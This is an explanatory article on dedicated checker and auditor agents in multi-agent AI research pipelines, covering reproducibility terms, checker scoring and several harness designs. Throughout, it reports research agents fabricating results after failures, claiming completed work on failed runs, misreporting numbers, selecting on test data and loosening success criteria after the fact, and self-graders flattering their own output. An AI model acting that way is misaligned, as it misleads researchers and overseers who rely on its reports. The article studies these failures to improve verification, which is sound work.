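# Dedicated auditors and reproducibility checkers in multi-agent research pipelines

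## Research pipelines, reproducibility claims and how a check is scored

An AI research agent is a program, built around a large language model, that can read files, write and run code, and report its findings. A multi-agent research pipeline divides one research project among several such agents. Some pipelines include a checker, an agent whose only task is to test whether another agent's reported results can be reproduced. The agent that runs the research and reports the results is called the producer.

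The auditor role exists because agents can now write complete papers whose numbers few people trace. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that readers of an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files behind it. Some developers add a separate checking agent, some prefer fixed rules that compare each reported number with stored evidence and leave little to a reviewer's judgment, and others have the agent that did the work check it. Most of the evidence on which approach catches the most errors comes from preprints from 2025 and 2026.

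### From plan to paper

In a typical pipeline, the producer plans an experiment, writes the code, runs it, analyzes the output and writes the paper. If several agents share these steps, they are together the producer. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built a research agent of this kind in *MLR-Bench*. A language model proposes an idea and writes the research proposal, and a coding agent runs the experiments. A language model that can read figures then writes the paper from the coding agent's output, so the model that writes up a result may not have run any of the experiments.

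In an invented example, a producer plans to compare two training methods, A and B, "over five seeds". A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, so five seeds mean five runs with different random starts. A beats B by 3.0, 2.5, 1.9 and 1.0 points in four runs and loses by 2.1 points in the fifth. At the analysis step, the producer drops the fifth run and averages the other four, and the paper then includes the sentence "A beats B by 2.1 points over five seeds". The mean over all five runs is 1.26 points.

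The omission changes both the size of the advantage and how certain it is. On the four runs that the producer kept, a standard 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) goes from about 0.7 to 3.5 points, all of it above zero. On all five runs it goes from about −1.2 to 3.8, which includes zero, so the full data do not establish that A is better.

A checker can run after the analysis or after the writing. Suppose the analysis produced five result files but averaged only four numbers. A checker that runs after the analysis can find the mismatch by comparing the average with the files, but it can't check the phrase "over five seeds" because that hasn't been written yet. A checker that runs after the writing can test that sentence, but other work may already depend on the number by then. A pipeline can also make the check a gate, which work can't pass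 until it meets a stated condition.

Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI across the whole research process, that errors from early stages can grow in later ones, which is some reason to check early. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) measured this on one model-training task, where 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that was not real. Running the same configuration twice changed the result more than most configuration changes did, and the agents mistook this noise for progress. Some systems also repeat stages. In AFS, a platform described in *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026), an analysis agent reads each result and chooses the next step, so a project may go through many rounds of experiments before anyone writes a paper.

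### What a checker tests

A reproducibility claim is a claim that a reported result follows from the stated data, code and settings, and that re-running them would produce it again. The terminology is unsettled. The National Academies, in *New report examines reproducibility and replicability in science* (2019), reserve "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and "replicability" for consistent results across separate studies of the same question. The Center for Open Science, in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability*, also uses "robustness" for the same question and data under justifiable alternative analyses.

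In the five-seed example, a reproduction re-runs the producer's code on the producer's data with the five original seeds, and should return 1.26. A replication gathers new data and tests again whether A beats B. A robustness test keeps the data and changes a choice that the producer could reasonably have made differently, such as the evaluation measure. The checker's task is reproduction, so a pass, even one that matches to the second decimal, doesn't show whether A's advantage would hold on new data or under different choices.

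Reproducing a result requires access to the materials behind it. The University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility* reports on an examination of 600 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Most results were reproduced where data and code were available, but most papers do not share them. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 24 runnable AI research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces that a reader needs to reproduce a run.

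Artifacts are the files that research produces, such as code, data, logs, model weights and results tables. A provenance record links a reported number to the run, code version and data that produced it. A checker can just read the artifacts, or it can also re-execute the work, which means running the code or analysis again. Reading is enough to expose the dropped seed if the fifth result file still exists. If the producer deleted the file and the run isn't in any log, only re-execution would recover the −2.1.

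A peer reviewer, unlike a checker, judges merit, which means whether the question matters and whether the work answers it. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two jobs separate. In its benchmark, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions scientists had proposed. One list of questions covers integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper trace to the logs. Another covers whether the work is complete and meets the scientist's standard. A checker answers integrity questions, and a dull paper can pass all of them.

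A unit test is even narrower: a small program that checks whether one piece of code returns the expected output for a given input. The function that averaged four numbers and returned 2.1 would pass its unit test, because 2.1 is the correct mean. The error lies in the numbers the producer gave the function and in the sentence the producer wrote afterwards.

Different reviewers can address the same questions. In self-review, the producer reviews its own work in the session that produced it. In fresh-session review, the same model reviews the work in a new session, without the earlier conversation. In cross-model review, a different model, usually from another developer, reviews the work. A dedicated checker has no task other than checking, and may run on the producer's model or a different one.

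### The errors a checker should catch

Agents tend to fabricate results outright after a failure. Chen and colleagues read their coding agent's execution logs and found that when an experiment crashed or a software dependency would not install, the agent often generated synthetic results and carried on without reporting the failure. It did this even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate. A producing agent's claim that it has finished is also weak evidence. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which 641 of the 849 failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete.

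Agents can also drop runs by accident rather than to hide bad results. In one case from *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical kernels at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then built a completion checker from the same script, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments never ran. A check for dropped runs has to start from the original plan, because a list of launched runs leaves out the same experiments.

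The most common fault among individual numbers is a real value in the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. They found 53 without proper support, of which 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. Such misplaced values made up 81% of the unsupported numbers after weighting to represent all the numbers in the papers. One paper credited the proposed method with a score from the baseline. Another gave a standard deviation as an error rate, and a third presented a single seed's result as the mean of three. The benchmark's judge also noted a paper that claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine, much like the invented example. The other six of the 53 numbers had no source in the files, but they may not be invented, since an agent may compute a value and never save it.

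Test-data leakage occurs when data reserved for the final test influence development, so that the test score overstates how well the method performs. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for it in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, using an artificial classification task that neither could have seen in training. They found no sign that either system accessed the test data during training. However, both chose which experiments to report using an internal score that had access to test results. The score favoured experiments that did well on the test even when their training or validation results were poor, which amounts to selecting on the test set. Both systems also sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the supplied one, without disclosing this in the papers they wrote.

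Finally, a claim can be too broad for its evidence even when every number is right. If training method A beats method B on one dataset, that result doesn't support the general claim "A is the better training method". This error is the hardest to detect by comparing files, because the checker has to judge what a sentence implies.

### How common the errors are

The IdeaHorizon Team cite a widely repeated figure that 80% of agent runs in an open-ended research benchmark produced fabricated or invalid results. The figure comes from *MLR-Bench*, in which an automated judge made of language models, with access to the code and logs, flagged such results in eight of ten tasks. Claude Code ran all the tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In a separate analysis, human annotators confirmed faked results in more than half of the ten tasks, both for Chen and colleagues' own agent and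 for The AI Scientist v2. The finding is solid for those systems on those tasks, but ten tasks are too few to establish a general rate.

*MLReplicate* (2026) collected 45 manuscripts from six autonomous research systems, and its human reviewers found invented results and reproducibility failures across all six. Its much-quoted 59% figure for fabricated or unsupported claims is a share of reviews, not papers. As *RECLAIM* (2026) explains, human reviewers reported such claims in 59% of their reviews of the ten manuscripts that automated review had accepted.

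The largest recent count is that of Lee and colleagues, published in October 2026. Of 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. The reasons overlap, since one paper can fail in several ways:

| Reason for failure | Submissions (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 |
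| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none. The agents rarely fabricated results by hard-coding them, whereas such fabrication dominated the ten tasks of *MLR-Bench*. This difference is consistent with a shift from made-up data towards careless or flattering reports of real work, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two benchmarks differ in tasks, models and judges.

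The 84% failure rate also depends on a strict rule that fails a submission if it misses a single criterion. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that 469 of the 2,376 individual criteria failed, about one in five. They then had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, re-grade 30 of the submissions with the same rubric. It passed 12, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so the ranking does not seem to come from a judge favouring its own developer, but the absolute failure rate varies considerably with the choice of judge.

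### Scoring a checker

Evaluators score a checker by comparing its verdicts on a set of claims with what they already know to be true. Suppose a producer makes 100 claims and 30 are wrong. The checker catches 21 of the wrong claims but also blocks seven correct ones.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Sound claims | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

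Precision is the share of blocked claims that are wrong, which here is 21 of 28, or 75%. Recall is the share of wrong claims that the checker catches, which is 21 of 30, or 70%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. It is 0.72 here, and it is low if either one is low. A false acceptance is a wrong claim that the checker passes, and there are nine. A false block is a sound claim that the checker rejects or holds up, and there are seven.

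Verifier gain, unlike these figures, measures how far a reader can trust the pipeline's output. It is the share of accepted claims that are correct, minus the share of claims that were correct before checking. The checker passes 72 claims, of which 63 are correct, so the share rises from 70% to 87.5%, a gain of 17.5 points.

Gain alone can mislead. A checker that passed one sound claim and blocked the other 99 claims would be useless, yet it would score a gain of 30 points. Gain also depends on the producer. If the same checker as before reviews 1,000 claims of which only 50 are wrong, and again catches 70% of the wrong ones and blocks 10% of the sound ones, it catches 35 errors and blocks 95 sound claims. Precision drops from 75% to 27%, and gain shrinks to 3.3 points. Scores from a benchmark full of bad papers will therefore overstate what a checker adds to a careful producer's work.

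Precision can also mislead because some authors count the opposite class as a hit. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that certifies numbers as traceable, and they define precision as the share of certified numbers that really are traceable. Under that definition, the same verdicts in the table give the checker a precision of 63 out of 72, or 87.5%, and a recall of 63 out of 70, or 90%.

A checker may also need a verdict between pass and block. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program did not certify 31 of the genuine result claims in their held-out sample, but human annotators judged 19 of those to be traceable. A pipeline that treated "not verified" as "false" would have wrongly blocked those 19. The human labels are also open to doubt. The two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48 claims they both labeled, but only after one of them had revised four labels to fit the written rules.

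## The case for a separate checking agent

Developers who prefer a separate checker see a weakness in self-review, because an agent that has spent hours on a task interprets its results in light of its own plans, reasoning and interim conclusions. A new agent lacks that history, and its developer can tell it to look for faults without also asking it to finish the work.

Anthropic made the case for a separate checking agent in a 2026 engineering post about building web applications with its Claude models. Agents asked to grade their own output tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst on subjective work such as visual design, but agents also misjudged work that had a verifiable outcome. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* quotes Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead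 at Anthropic Labs, who calls separating the worker from the judge "a strong lever". Anthropic concedes that separation alone doesn't remove the leniency, because the judge is still a language model and inclined to be generous to the output of language models. But it found that making a standalone evaluator skeptical was far easier than making the producing agent critical of its own work.

Yang, Li and Li (2026) designed *ARIS*, an open-source system for machine-learning research, on the assumption that any long task performed by a single agent is unreliable. They worry most about "plausible unsupported success", where a paper looks finished, its claims go beyond the evidence, and later readers adopt the producer's framing without noticing. They also warn that a producer working to raise a review score will try to deceive the reviewer, which is a reason to have the reviewer read the files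 instead of the producer's account of them.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's system has three agents. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The generator builds the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and reviews its own work before handing it over. The evaluator then opens the running application through Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the application's APIs and the state of its database.

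Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on a contract that defines what "done" means. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. One contract had 27 criteria for a level editor alone. After the sprint, the evaluator grades the result on several measures, and the sprint fails if any score is below its minimum. Because the two agents settle the criteria before any coding, the generator can't redefine success afterwards to fit what it built.

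The first evaluators found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work, and they rarely tested unusual cases. The developer read their logs, looked for verdicts a person would have disagreed with, and rewrote the prompt. The grading became reasonable only after several rounds of this, and bugs in deeply nested features still got through. A separate checker therefore needs to be calibrated by someone who can recognize a wrong verdict.

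Anthropic compared the full system with a single agent on one task, building a program for making retro video games, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The game in the single agent's version did not respond to input, while the game in the full system's version was playable. The full system cost more than 20 times as much to run. It also had a planner and sprints, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

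A later run on Claude Opus 4.6, which took about four hours and cost $124, shows the evaluator's contribution more clearly. The generator built a music production program and tested it before handing it over, but the evaluator still found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. With the newer model, however, the generator could handle more tasks reliably by itself, and Anthropic considers the evaluator unnecessary overhead on those tasks.

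Anthropic advises adding an evaluator when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. Whether a model has reached that limit is harder to judge in research than in software. Anyone who plays a game can see if it is broken, but a paper that leaves one of five runs out of its average looks just like a paper that includes all five.

### How often verification is missing or wrong

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures across seven multi-agent systems. They read about 150 execution traces (logs of what the agents wrote and did) and sorted the failures into a taxonomy of 14 types, called MAST. Three annotators then tested the definitions on shared traces until they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After OpenAI's o1 model matched human labels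 with a kappa of 0.77, it labeled the full set of 1,642 traces.

Task verification is one of MAST's three categories, and Elina (2026), in *Maat*, gives its share as 23.5%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the three types within it:

| Type of verification failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| No verification, or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Stopping before the task is complete | 6.2% |

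*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) lists the shares of all 14 failure types, which add up to about 100%. They are therefore shares of the recorded failures, and a system that fails rarely could have the same percentages as one that fails often. Missing and incorrect verification together make up 17.3% of failures.

This only partly supports adding a checker. A checker addresses the 8.2% in which nobody checked properly, but in the 9.1% an agent did check and accepted a wrong result. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later taxonomy for agents that do not share a workspace, adds a failure called "detection without consequence" and treats incorrect verification as its nearest match in MAST. Anthropic's early evaluators fit that description, since they found real bugs and approved the work anyway.

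*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* went through peer review for the NeurIPS conference, unlike most of the evidence on research checkers. But its traces come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet working on coding, mathematics and general assistance tasks. Its percentages may be quite different for current models doing research.

### What the checker is told and what is withheld

Like ARIS, two other research systems specify the checker's role in detail. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes computational materials research from an idea to a manuscript. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (Zhuang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company, uses to adapt published methods to its recommendation models. Both systems are harnesses, meaning software that controls what input a language model gets, which tools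 it has and when it runs.

In ARIS, the producer gives the reviewer a list of file paths and an objective, and the reviewer opens the files itself. The producer is not allowed to summarize the files first, because the reviewer would then be assessing the summary. Developers can choose whether the reviewer remembers earlier rounds. A reviewer with memory can confirm that the producer fixed the problems it raised, while a fresh reviewer is not influenced by its earlier opinions. ARIS requires a fresh reviewer for the audit that compares the numbers in a paper with the result files.

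MatHarness gives its checker, the Auditor, more background: the research objective, the current plan, recent actions, the evidence, the claims and any open problems. The prompt tells the Auditor to assume that the producer "may be cutting corners or reporting broken results" and to prove whether this is so. The Auditor must read file contents and the verbatim log, because the producer's account may be incomplete. It judges whether the producer did the actual task with the required methods, and whether the results are valid by the standards of the field.

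The same prompt limits this suspicion with a fairness rule. The Auditor does not get the target paper or its numbers, and it may flag a result only if it is invalid on its face, never merely because it differs from a particular value. An auditor told to expect a value of 3 could reject an honestly obtained 1.26, or accept a fabricated 3 without checking any files.

Zhuang and colleagues split the checking between two agents, which work in separate sessions and never see the producer's private reasoning. The first receives the instructions for the step, the producer's output and the available evidence, such as the source paper, code, logs and measurements. It lists specific problems and is told not to rewrite the output or suggest unrelated improvements.

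The second checker looks for omissions without seeing the output. It lists the information required, based on the instructions for the current step and a description of what the next step needs. The harness then compares this list with the output and reports any missing items to the producer. The reasoning is that a checker who reads only a finished document will notice wrong statements but may overlook things the producer never wrote.

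Let x be the step's input, z the producer's output, E the evidence and g the needs of the next step. The first checker computes a set of objections C from x, z and E. The second computes a set of requirements R from x and g alone. O contains the requirements in R that z does not meet. The output goes to the next step only when C and O are both empty.

### Tools, verdicts and budgets

ARIS reviewers have one of three levels of access. They can read only the manuscript, also read result files and other supporting artifacts, or inspect the whole code repository. The audits of experiments and reported numbers use repository access. Yang and colleagues caution that this may send confidential code to another company's model, and ARIS doesn't yet have a reviewer that runs locally.

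Its audit has three stages:

1. A reviewer inspects the evaluation code and outputs. It looks for scores without a matching file, reference answers that a model generated, metrics that the code never computes, and claims that go beyond the datasets or seeds tested.
2. ARIS marks each claim as supported, partially supported or invalidated. A claim that failed the first stage can't count as fully supported. The inventory of ARIS's components lists this stage as running without a reviewer model, so it is less independent than the other two.
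3. A fresh reviewer compares the numbers in the manuscript with the raw results and settings. It gives each claim a status such as an exact match, acceptable rounding, a mismatched number or missing evidence. Reporting only the best seed is among the faults it looks for.

The MatHarness Auditor can also recompute results with different software. The project in its case study calculated how atoms arrange themselves on copper-zinc surfaces. The main results came from density functional theory (DFT), a slow and relatively accurate method. The Auditor cross-checked them with machine-learned models that estimate the same energies much faster, and compared two of these models, CHGNet and MACE, to see whether the direction of an effect depended on the model. This is closer to a robustness test than to a reproduction.

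Each audit ends in one of seven verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Continue | No important problem |
| Validate | Run a missing test or control |
| Replan | Keep the goal and change the plan |
| Reframe | Reconsider the goal |
| Reject | Remove or weaken an unsupported claim |
| Recover | Return to an earlier stable state |
| Escalate | Ask a human |

"Validate" fills the gap between pass and block, for claims that lack support but may still be true.

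The systems limit their work in different ways. ARIS repeats its general review loop for up to four rounds by default, stopping early if the reviewer gives at least 6 out of 10 and the producer has resolved every critical problem. Users can choose a lighter or heavier run, which changes the number of papers, experiments and rounds, but the main reviewer always uses its highest reasoning setting. Zhuang and colleagues cap the number of repairs, after which the harness stops, returns to an earlier version or requests help.

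In MatHarness, a cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screens every step and passes only suspicious ones to Claude Opus 4.8 for a deep audit. Certain events also trigger an audit, including a new claim, repeated failures, a change of goal and an attempt to end the project. Fei and colleagues estimate that the most expensive single call, a deep audit, cost about $0.006, and that all language-model calls together cost no more than the low tens of dollars. The simulations used about 970 GPU-hours. However, the Auditor had a monthly token limit that the project had to work around.

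| | Anthropic's harness | ARIS | MatHarness | Kuaishou's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work it checks | Web applications | Machine-learning papers | Materials simulations and manuscripts | Adaptations of published methods |
| Checker's model | Claude, like the generator | Another family, recommended | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2, like the producer |
| What it receives | Agreed criteria and the running application | File paths and an objective | Goal, plan, files, log and claims | First checker: output and evidence. Second: needs of the next step |
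| What it does not receive | Not specified | The producer's summary | Target numbers | Producer's reasoning. The second also never sees the output |
| Main tools | Browser, interface and database tests | File or repository access | File access and recomputation | Comparison with evidence and requirements |
| Output | Scores and bug reports | Scores, action items and a status per claim | One of seven verdicts | Objections and missing items |
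| Limit | A pass per sprint, later moved to the end of the build | Four review rounds by default | Deep audits only on flagged steps | Fixed number of repairs |

### The five-seed example in MatHarness

Suppose the producer in the five-seed example works inside MatHarness. It has just proposed the claim "A beats B by 2.1 points over five seeds", and a new claim triggers an audit. The Auditor's instructions, adapted here from the MatHarness prompt, might read:

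> You supervise another agent's research. Your job is to find out whether that agent took shortcuts. Read the plan, the result files, the analysis script and the full log as well as the summary. Reject a result only if the evidence shows that it is wrong or unsupported, not because it surprises you. Give one verdict and your reasons.

The Auditor would then work through these steps:

1. It reads the original plan, which lists five seeds.
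2. It looks in the results folder and finds five files, with differences of 3.0, 2.5, 1.9, 1.0 and −2.1 points.
3. It opens the analysis script and sees that the script loads only the first four files.
4. It writes its own short script to average all five, and gets 1.26. Averaging the first four gives 2.1, which explains the reported number.
5. It searches the log for a reason to exclude the fifth run, such as a crash or a corrupted file, and finds none.

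Its report could use the same fields as an actual audit record that Fei and colleagues reproduce, with the verdict added:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | New claim |
| Goal | Determine whether A beats B |
| Proposed conclusion | A beats B by 2.1 points over five seeds |
| Evidence | Plan, five result files, analysis script and log |
| Finding | The reported 2.1 is the mean of four runs. The mean of all five is 1.26, with a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 3.8 |
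| Problem | The analysis omits a planned run without a stated reason |
| Verdict | Reject |
| Required correction | Report all five runs and withdraw the claim that A is better |

The verdict depends on what the Auditor finds at steps 2 and 5. If the fifth file were missing, or the log recorded a hardware fault during that run, "validate" would be more appropriate, and the producer would have to rerun that seed.

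Kuaishou's second checker could also catch this error. Before seeing any results, it would list what the next step needs, including a score for each of the five planned seeds. The harness would then report that the fifth score is missing from the summary. This would work even if the checker didn't detect a problem itself, as long as the instructions for the step mention the five seeds.

### What the developers measured

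Fei and colleagues ran MatHarness on one project, which took several weeks and 13,679 tool calls. They count six material audits, not including routine recomputation. The most important concerned formate, a molecule that forms while the catalyst is working. The draft's central claim was that the shape of the copper surface determines whether formate draws zinc to the surface or drives it away. The Auditor noticed that the two calculations behind this claim differed in both the surface's shape and how densely formate covered it. New calculations showed that at low coverage formate draws zinc to both surfaces, so the claim was wrong. Re-running the original calculations would not have revealed the error, because they would have returned the same two numbers.

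Another audit stopped a comparison between surfaces because the calculations used different numerical settings. The producer repeated them with uniform settings, and the original ranking held. An evaluator who scores the audit by whether the ranking was true would call it a false block, but one who scores it by the evidence available at the time would call it correct, because the producer didn't yet have adequate support for the ranking.

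Fei and colleagues also tested the system on eight small cases, four valid and four with planted errors. MatHarness passed all four valid cases and caught all four errors. A single call to a language model without tools caught two of the errors and passed none of the valid cases. The comparison is too small to estimate an error rate, and it doesn't isolate the Auditor's effect, because the baseline also lacked tools, stored research records and specialist instructions. In a second test, adding a record of lessons from past failures raised the errors caught from 10 of 16 to 15 of 16. Fei and colleagues leave testing each component separately to future work.

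Zhuang and colleagues compared results before and after their checking loop. Of 15 sets of documents that the producer had prepared for reproducing published papers, 11 passed on the first attempt, and all 15 passed after up to three repairs. That increase is hard to interpret, because the checkers that requested the repairs also decided when the work passed. At the next stage, where the producer turns a proposal into code, the loop had mixed effects:

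| Measure of the code | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 92% | 97% |
| Observability (roughly, whether a run leaves enough output to inspect) | 67% | 100% |
| Alignment with the proposal | 50% | 52% |

The checkers got the producer to add missing parts but did little to make the code match the proposal, and a mismatch between paper and code was the most common integrity failure in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. A later audit of the 15 accepted sets traced all 479 sampled pieces of evidence to their sources, but found that the sets left out about one in eight blocks of the papers' method sections, some of which may not matter for a reproduction. Two recommendation changes that came through the full workflow improved business measures in live tests, but Kuaishou did not run the workflow without checkers for comparison.

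ARIS has the least quantitative evidence. In one documented overnight run of about eight hours, it went through four rounds of review, launched more than 20 experiments and removed claims that the evidence did not support. The score its reviewer gave the work rose from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10, but the producer was following that same reviewer's advice. Yang and colleagues do not generalize from this run. They propose a controlled test with at least 12 paper drafts, which would compare self-critique, two agents on the same model and two agents on different models, all with equal computing budgets. They have not yet run this test, so they have no measured comparison of ARIS with self-review.

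### Whether the checker is independent

The main objection to a separate checker is that it may not be independent. If it runs on the same model as the producer, the two have the same training and may make the same mistakes, however they are prompted. Elina points out that language-model evaluators can share failure modes with the systems they assess. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own design, where every agent runs on GLM-5.2. Separate sessions keep the producer's reasoning from the checkers, but they can't remove blind spots that all three agents share.

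ARIS addresses this by recommending, but not enforcing, a reviewer from another model family, such as a GPT model for work that a Claude model produced. Yang and colleagues base the recommendation on earlier research in which mixed groups of models gave more varied criticism, and say that their own run can't show that cross-family review is better.

Fei and colleagues argue that an auditor's independence should come from its method. Their deep audits used Claude Opus 4.8, as the research itself appears to have done, but they describe the Auditor's independence as "methodological rather than a second prompt over the same model". When the Auditor recalculates an energy with different software, the result depends on that software and its physical assumptions, not on whether the language model is inclined to believe the agent that produced the original value.

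This is a good answer for claims that a program can recompute, but the Auditor still has to decide what to recompute. In the five-seed example, it could copy the list of four files from the producer's script, calculate the average with different software, and get 2.1 again. The recomputation would be independent but would still leave out the fifth seed. Starting from the plan exposes the error, and the Auditor's language model decides whether to start there.

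A different method may also be less accurate than the one it is checking. Early in the copper-zinc project, a fast machine-learned model predicted that most molecules had little effect on where the zinc went. Slower DFT calculations contradicted this prediction, and the fast model had the wrong sign for molecules containing oxygen. In a later cross-check, a fast model matched DFT on the direction of the effect in 13 of 15 cases. The two mismatches are worth investigating, but they don't show that the original result was wrong.

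When a claim is too broad for its evidence, the Auditor can't catch the problem by recomputing a result. It has to judge the claim's wording, and if it runs on the same model as the producer, it may find that wording as reasonable as the producer did.

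## The case for rules and records over a reviewer's judgment

When a separate checker audits a claim, a language model still reads the evidence and judges whether the claim seems sound. Some developers want to remove that judgment wherever they can. They think a claim should pass because a program can confirm that a stored record supports it, not because another model finds it convincing. Good writing can't help a weak claim pass such a check, and the same claim with the same records always gets the same verdict.

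*ScientistOne* (2026) requires every claim to trace to a source through recorded evidence. A number must trace to a recorded output, such as an execution log, and a description of a method must trace to the code that implements it. A conclusion such as "A outperforms B" must follow from supporting claims about numbers or methods. *AutoResearch* (2026) similarly treats an experiment's output as only an observation until a separate verification step accepts it as evidence for a particular claim, even if the agents believe the task succeeded.

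Different claims need different records. In *ResearchLoop* (2026), a claim about what the protocol requires needs only the specification and an entry in a ledger. The claim that ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims needs records of controlled runs, fixed baselines, metrics chosen in advance and an audit file. Those records covered only one kind of audit, so the system accepted the claim only for that kind.

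*From Prose to Properties* (2026) starts from a format that lists each claim's conditions, its supporting experiments and what would disprove it. These fields help a reader find the evidence, but a program can't run them as checks, so the system adds an executable test to each claim.

### EviBound's two gates

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system with one gate before an experiment runs and another after it. Both gates rely on MLflow, a common program for tracking machine-learning experiments, which stores each run's metrics, files and status under a run identifier.

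Before the run:

1. The producer writes a contract that names the run identifier, the metrics and their allowed ranges, the files the run must produce and the status it must reach.
2. The gate checks that no field is missing, that a program could test each metric, and that no field contains a placeholder such as "TBD".
3. Three agents must all approve the contract, each with a confidence of at least 0.7. The producer gets up to two attempts to correct a rejected contract.

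After the run:

4. The gate looks up the identifier in MLflow and rejects the claim if no such run exists.
5. It checks that the run's status is "FINISHED".
6. It checks that every required file is present.
7. If the contract requires particular metrics, it checks that MLflow recorded each one and that the values are in range.

Steps 4 to 7 need no judgment, but step 3 depends on three language-model agents. A failure at step 7 sends the work back to the contract stage, on the assumption that the criteria were too strict or badly specified. The agents can then loosen the criteria after seeing the result, which partly defeats the purpose of fixing them in advance.

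Chen tested the system on eight short tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| System | Tasks verified | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for self-critique, no gates | 0 of 8 | 24 minutes |
| Second gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 | 28 minutes |
| Both gates | 7 of 8, with one blocked | 26 minutes |

With prompts alone, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks. Using both gates took two minutes longer than using prompts alone, or about 8.3%. The result with only the second gate is uncertain because Chen reports five verified tasks in one table and six in another.

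These results are weaker than they look. The agent without gates did not have to log anything in MLflow, so a missing record doesn't prove that it failed to do the work. Chen also reports that no false claims got through both gates, but the scoring procedure repeats the second gate's own checks, so a claim that passed the gate was very unlikely to fail the scoring.

The benefit of the first gate is also unclear. Chen counts two false claims against the system that had only the second gate, but that gate rejected both. The first gate saved the time spent on the failed runs. It also blocked a chart-export task because the contract contained a placeholder, and the same task passed with only the second gate. That could be a false block if the producer had merely filled in the contract badly.

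Chen ran each task once and argues that this is enough because a run identifier either exists or doesn't. That is true of the lookup, but an agent can finish and log a task on one attempt and fail to on the next. Eight tasks is also a very small sample. If one in five accepted claims were wrong, a sample of seven would contain no wrong claims about 21% of the time. Some of the tasks were also very simple, including one that required only a file recording the Python version and installed packages. The test shows that such gates can add little overhead, but not how often they would catch a wrong research claim.

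EviBound would also miss the dropped seed in the five-seed example. All five runs finished and saved their files, so each would pass on its own. The gate could catch the error only by comparing the runs with the average, and Chen leaves comparisons across runs outside the system's scope.

### Study contracts

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, apply the contract to the whole study instead of a single task. A human approves the specification before the first run, and the producer can't change it afterwards without invalidating the approval. They write a contract as C = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, Π). For the five-seed example, it might contain:

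| Part | Meaning | In the five-seed example |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Question and limit on claims | Does A beat B on this dataset? No claims about other datasets |
| D | Identity of the data | Dataset version and test split |
| A | Methods to compare | A and B |
| M | Metrics and decision rules | Mean difference over five seeds. A is "better" only if the 95% interval excludes zero |
| R | Expected runs | A and B on each of seeds 1 to 5, so ten runs |
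| O | Required evidence | A result file for every run |
| H | Approval | The researcher who approved the plan |
| Π | Permitted changes | Repeat a crashed run up to twice with the same seed |

The limit on claims stops a narrow result from supporting a broad conclusion. For example, if a study has no test at an outside site, the system can accept a claim about a benchmark but block a claim about performance across several sites. An agent may draft the contract and propose changes, but only an authenticated person can approve them, and a chat message doesn't count as approval.

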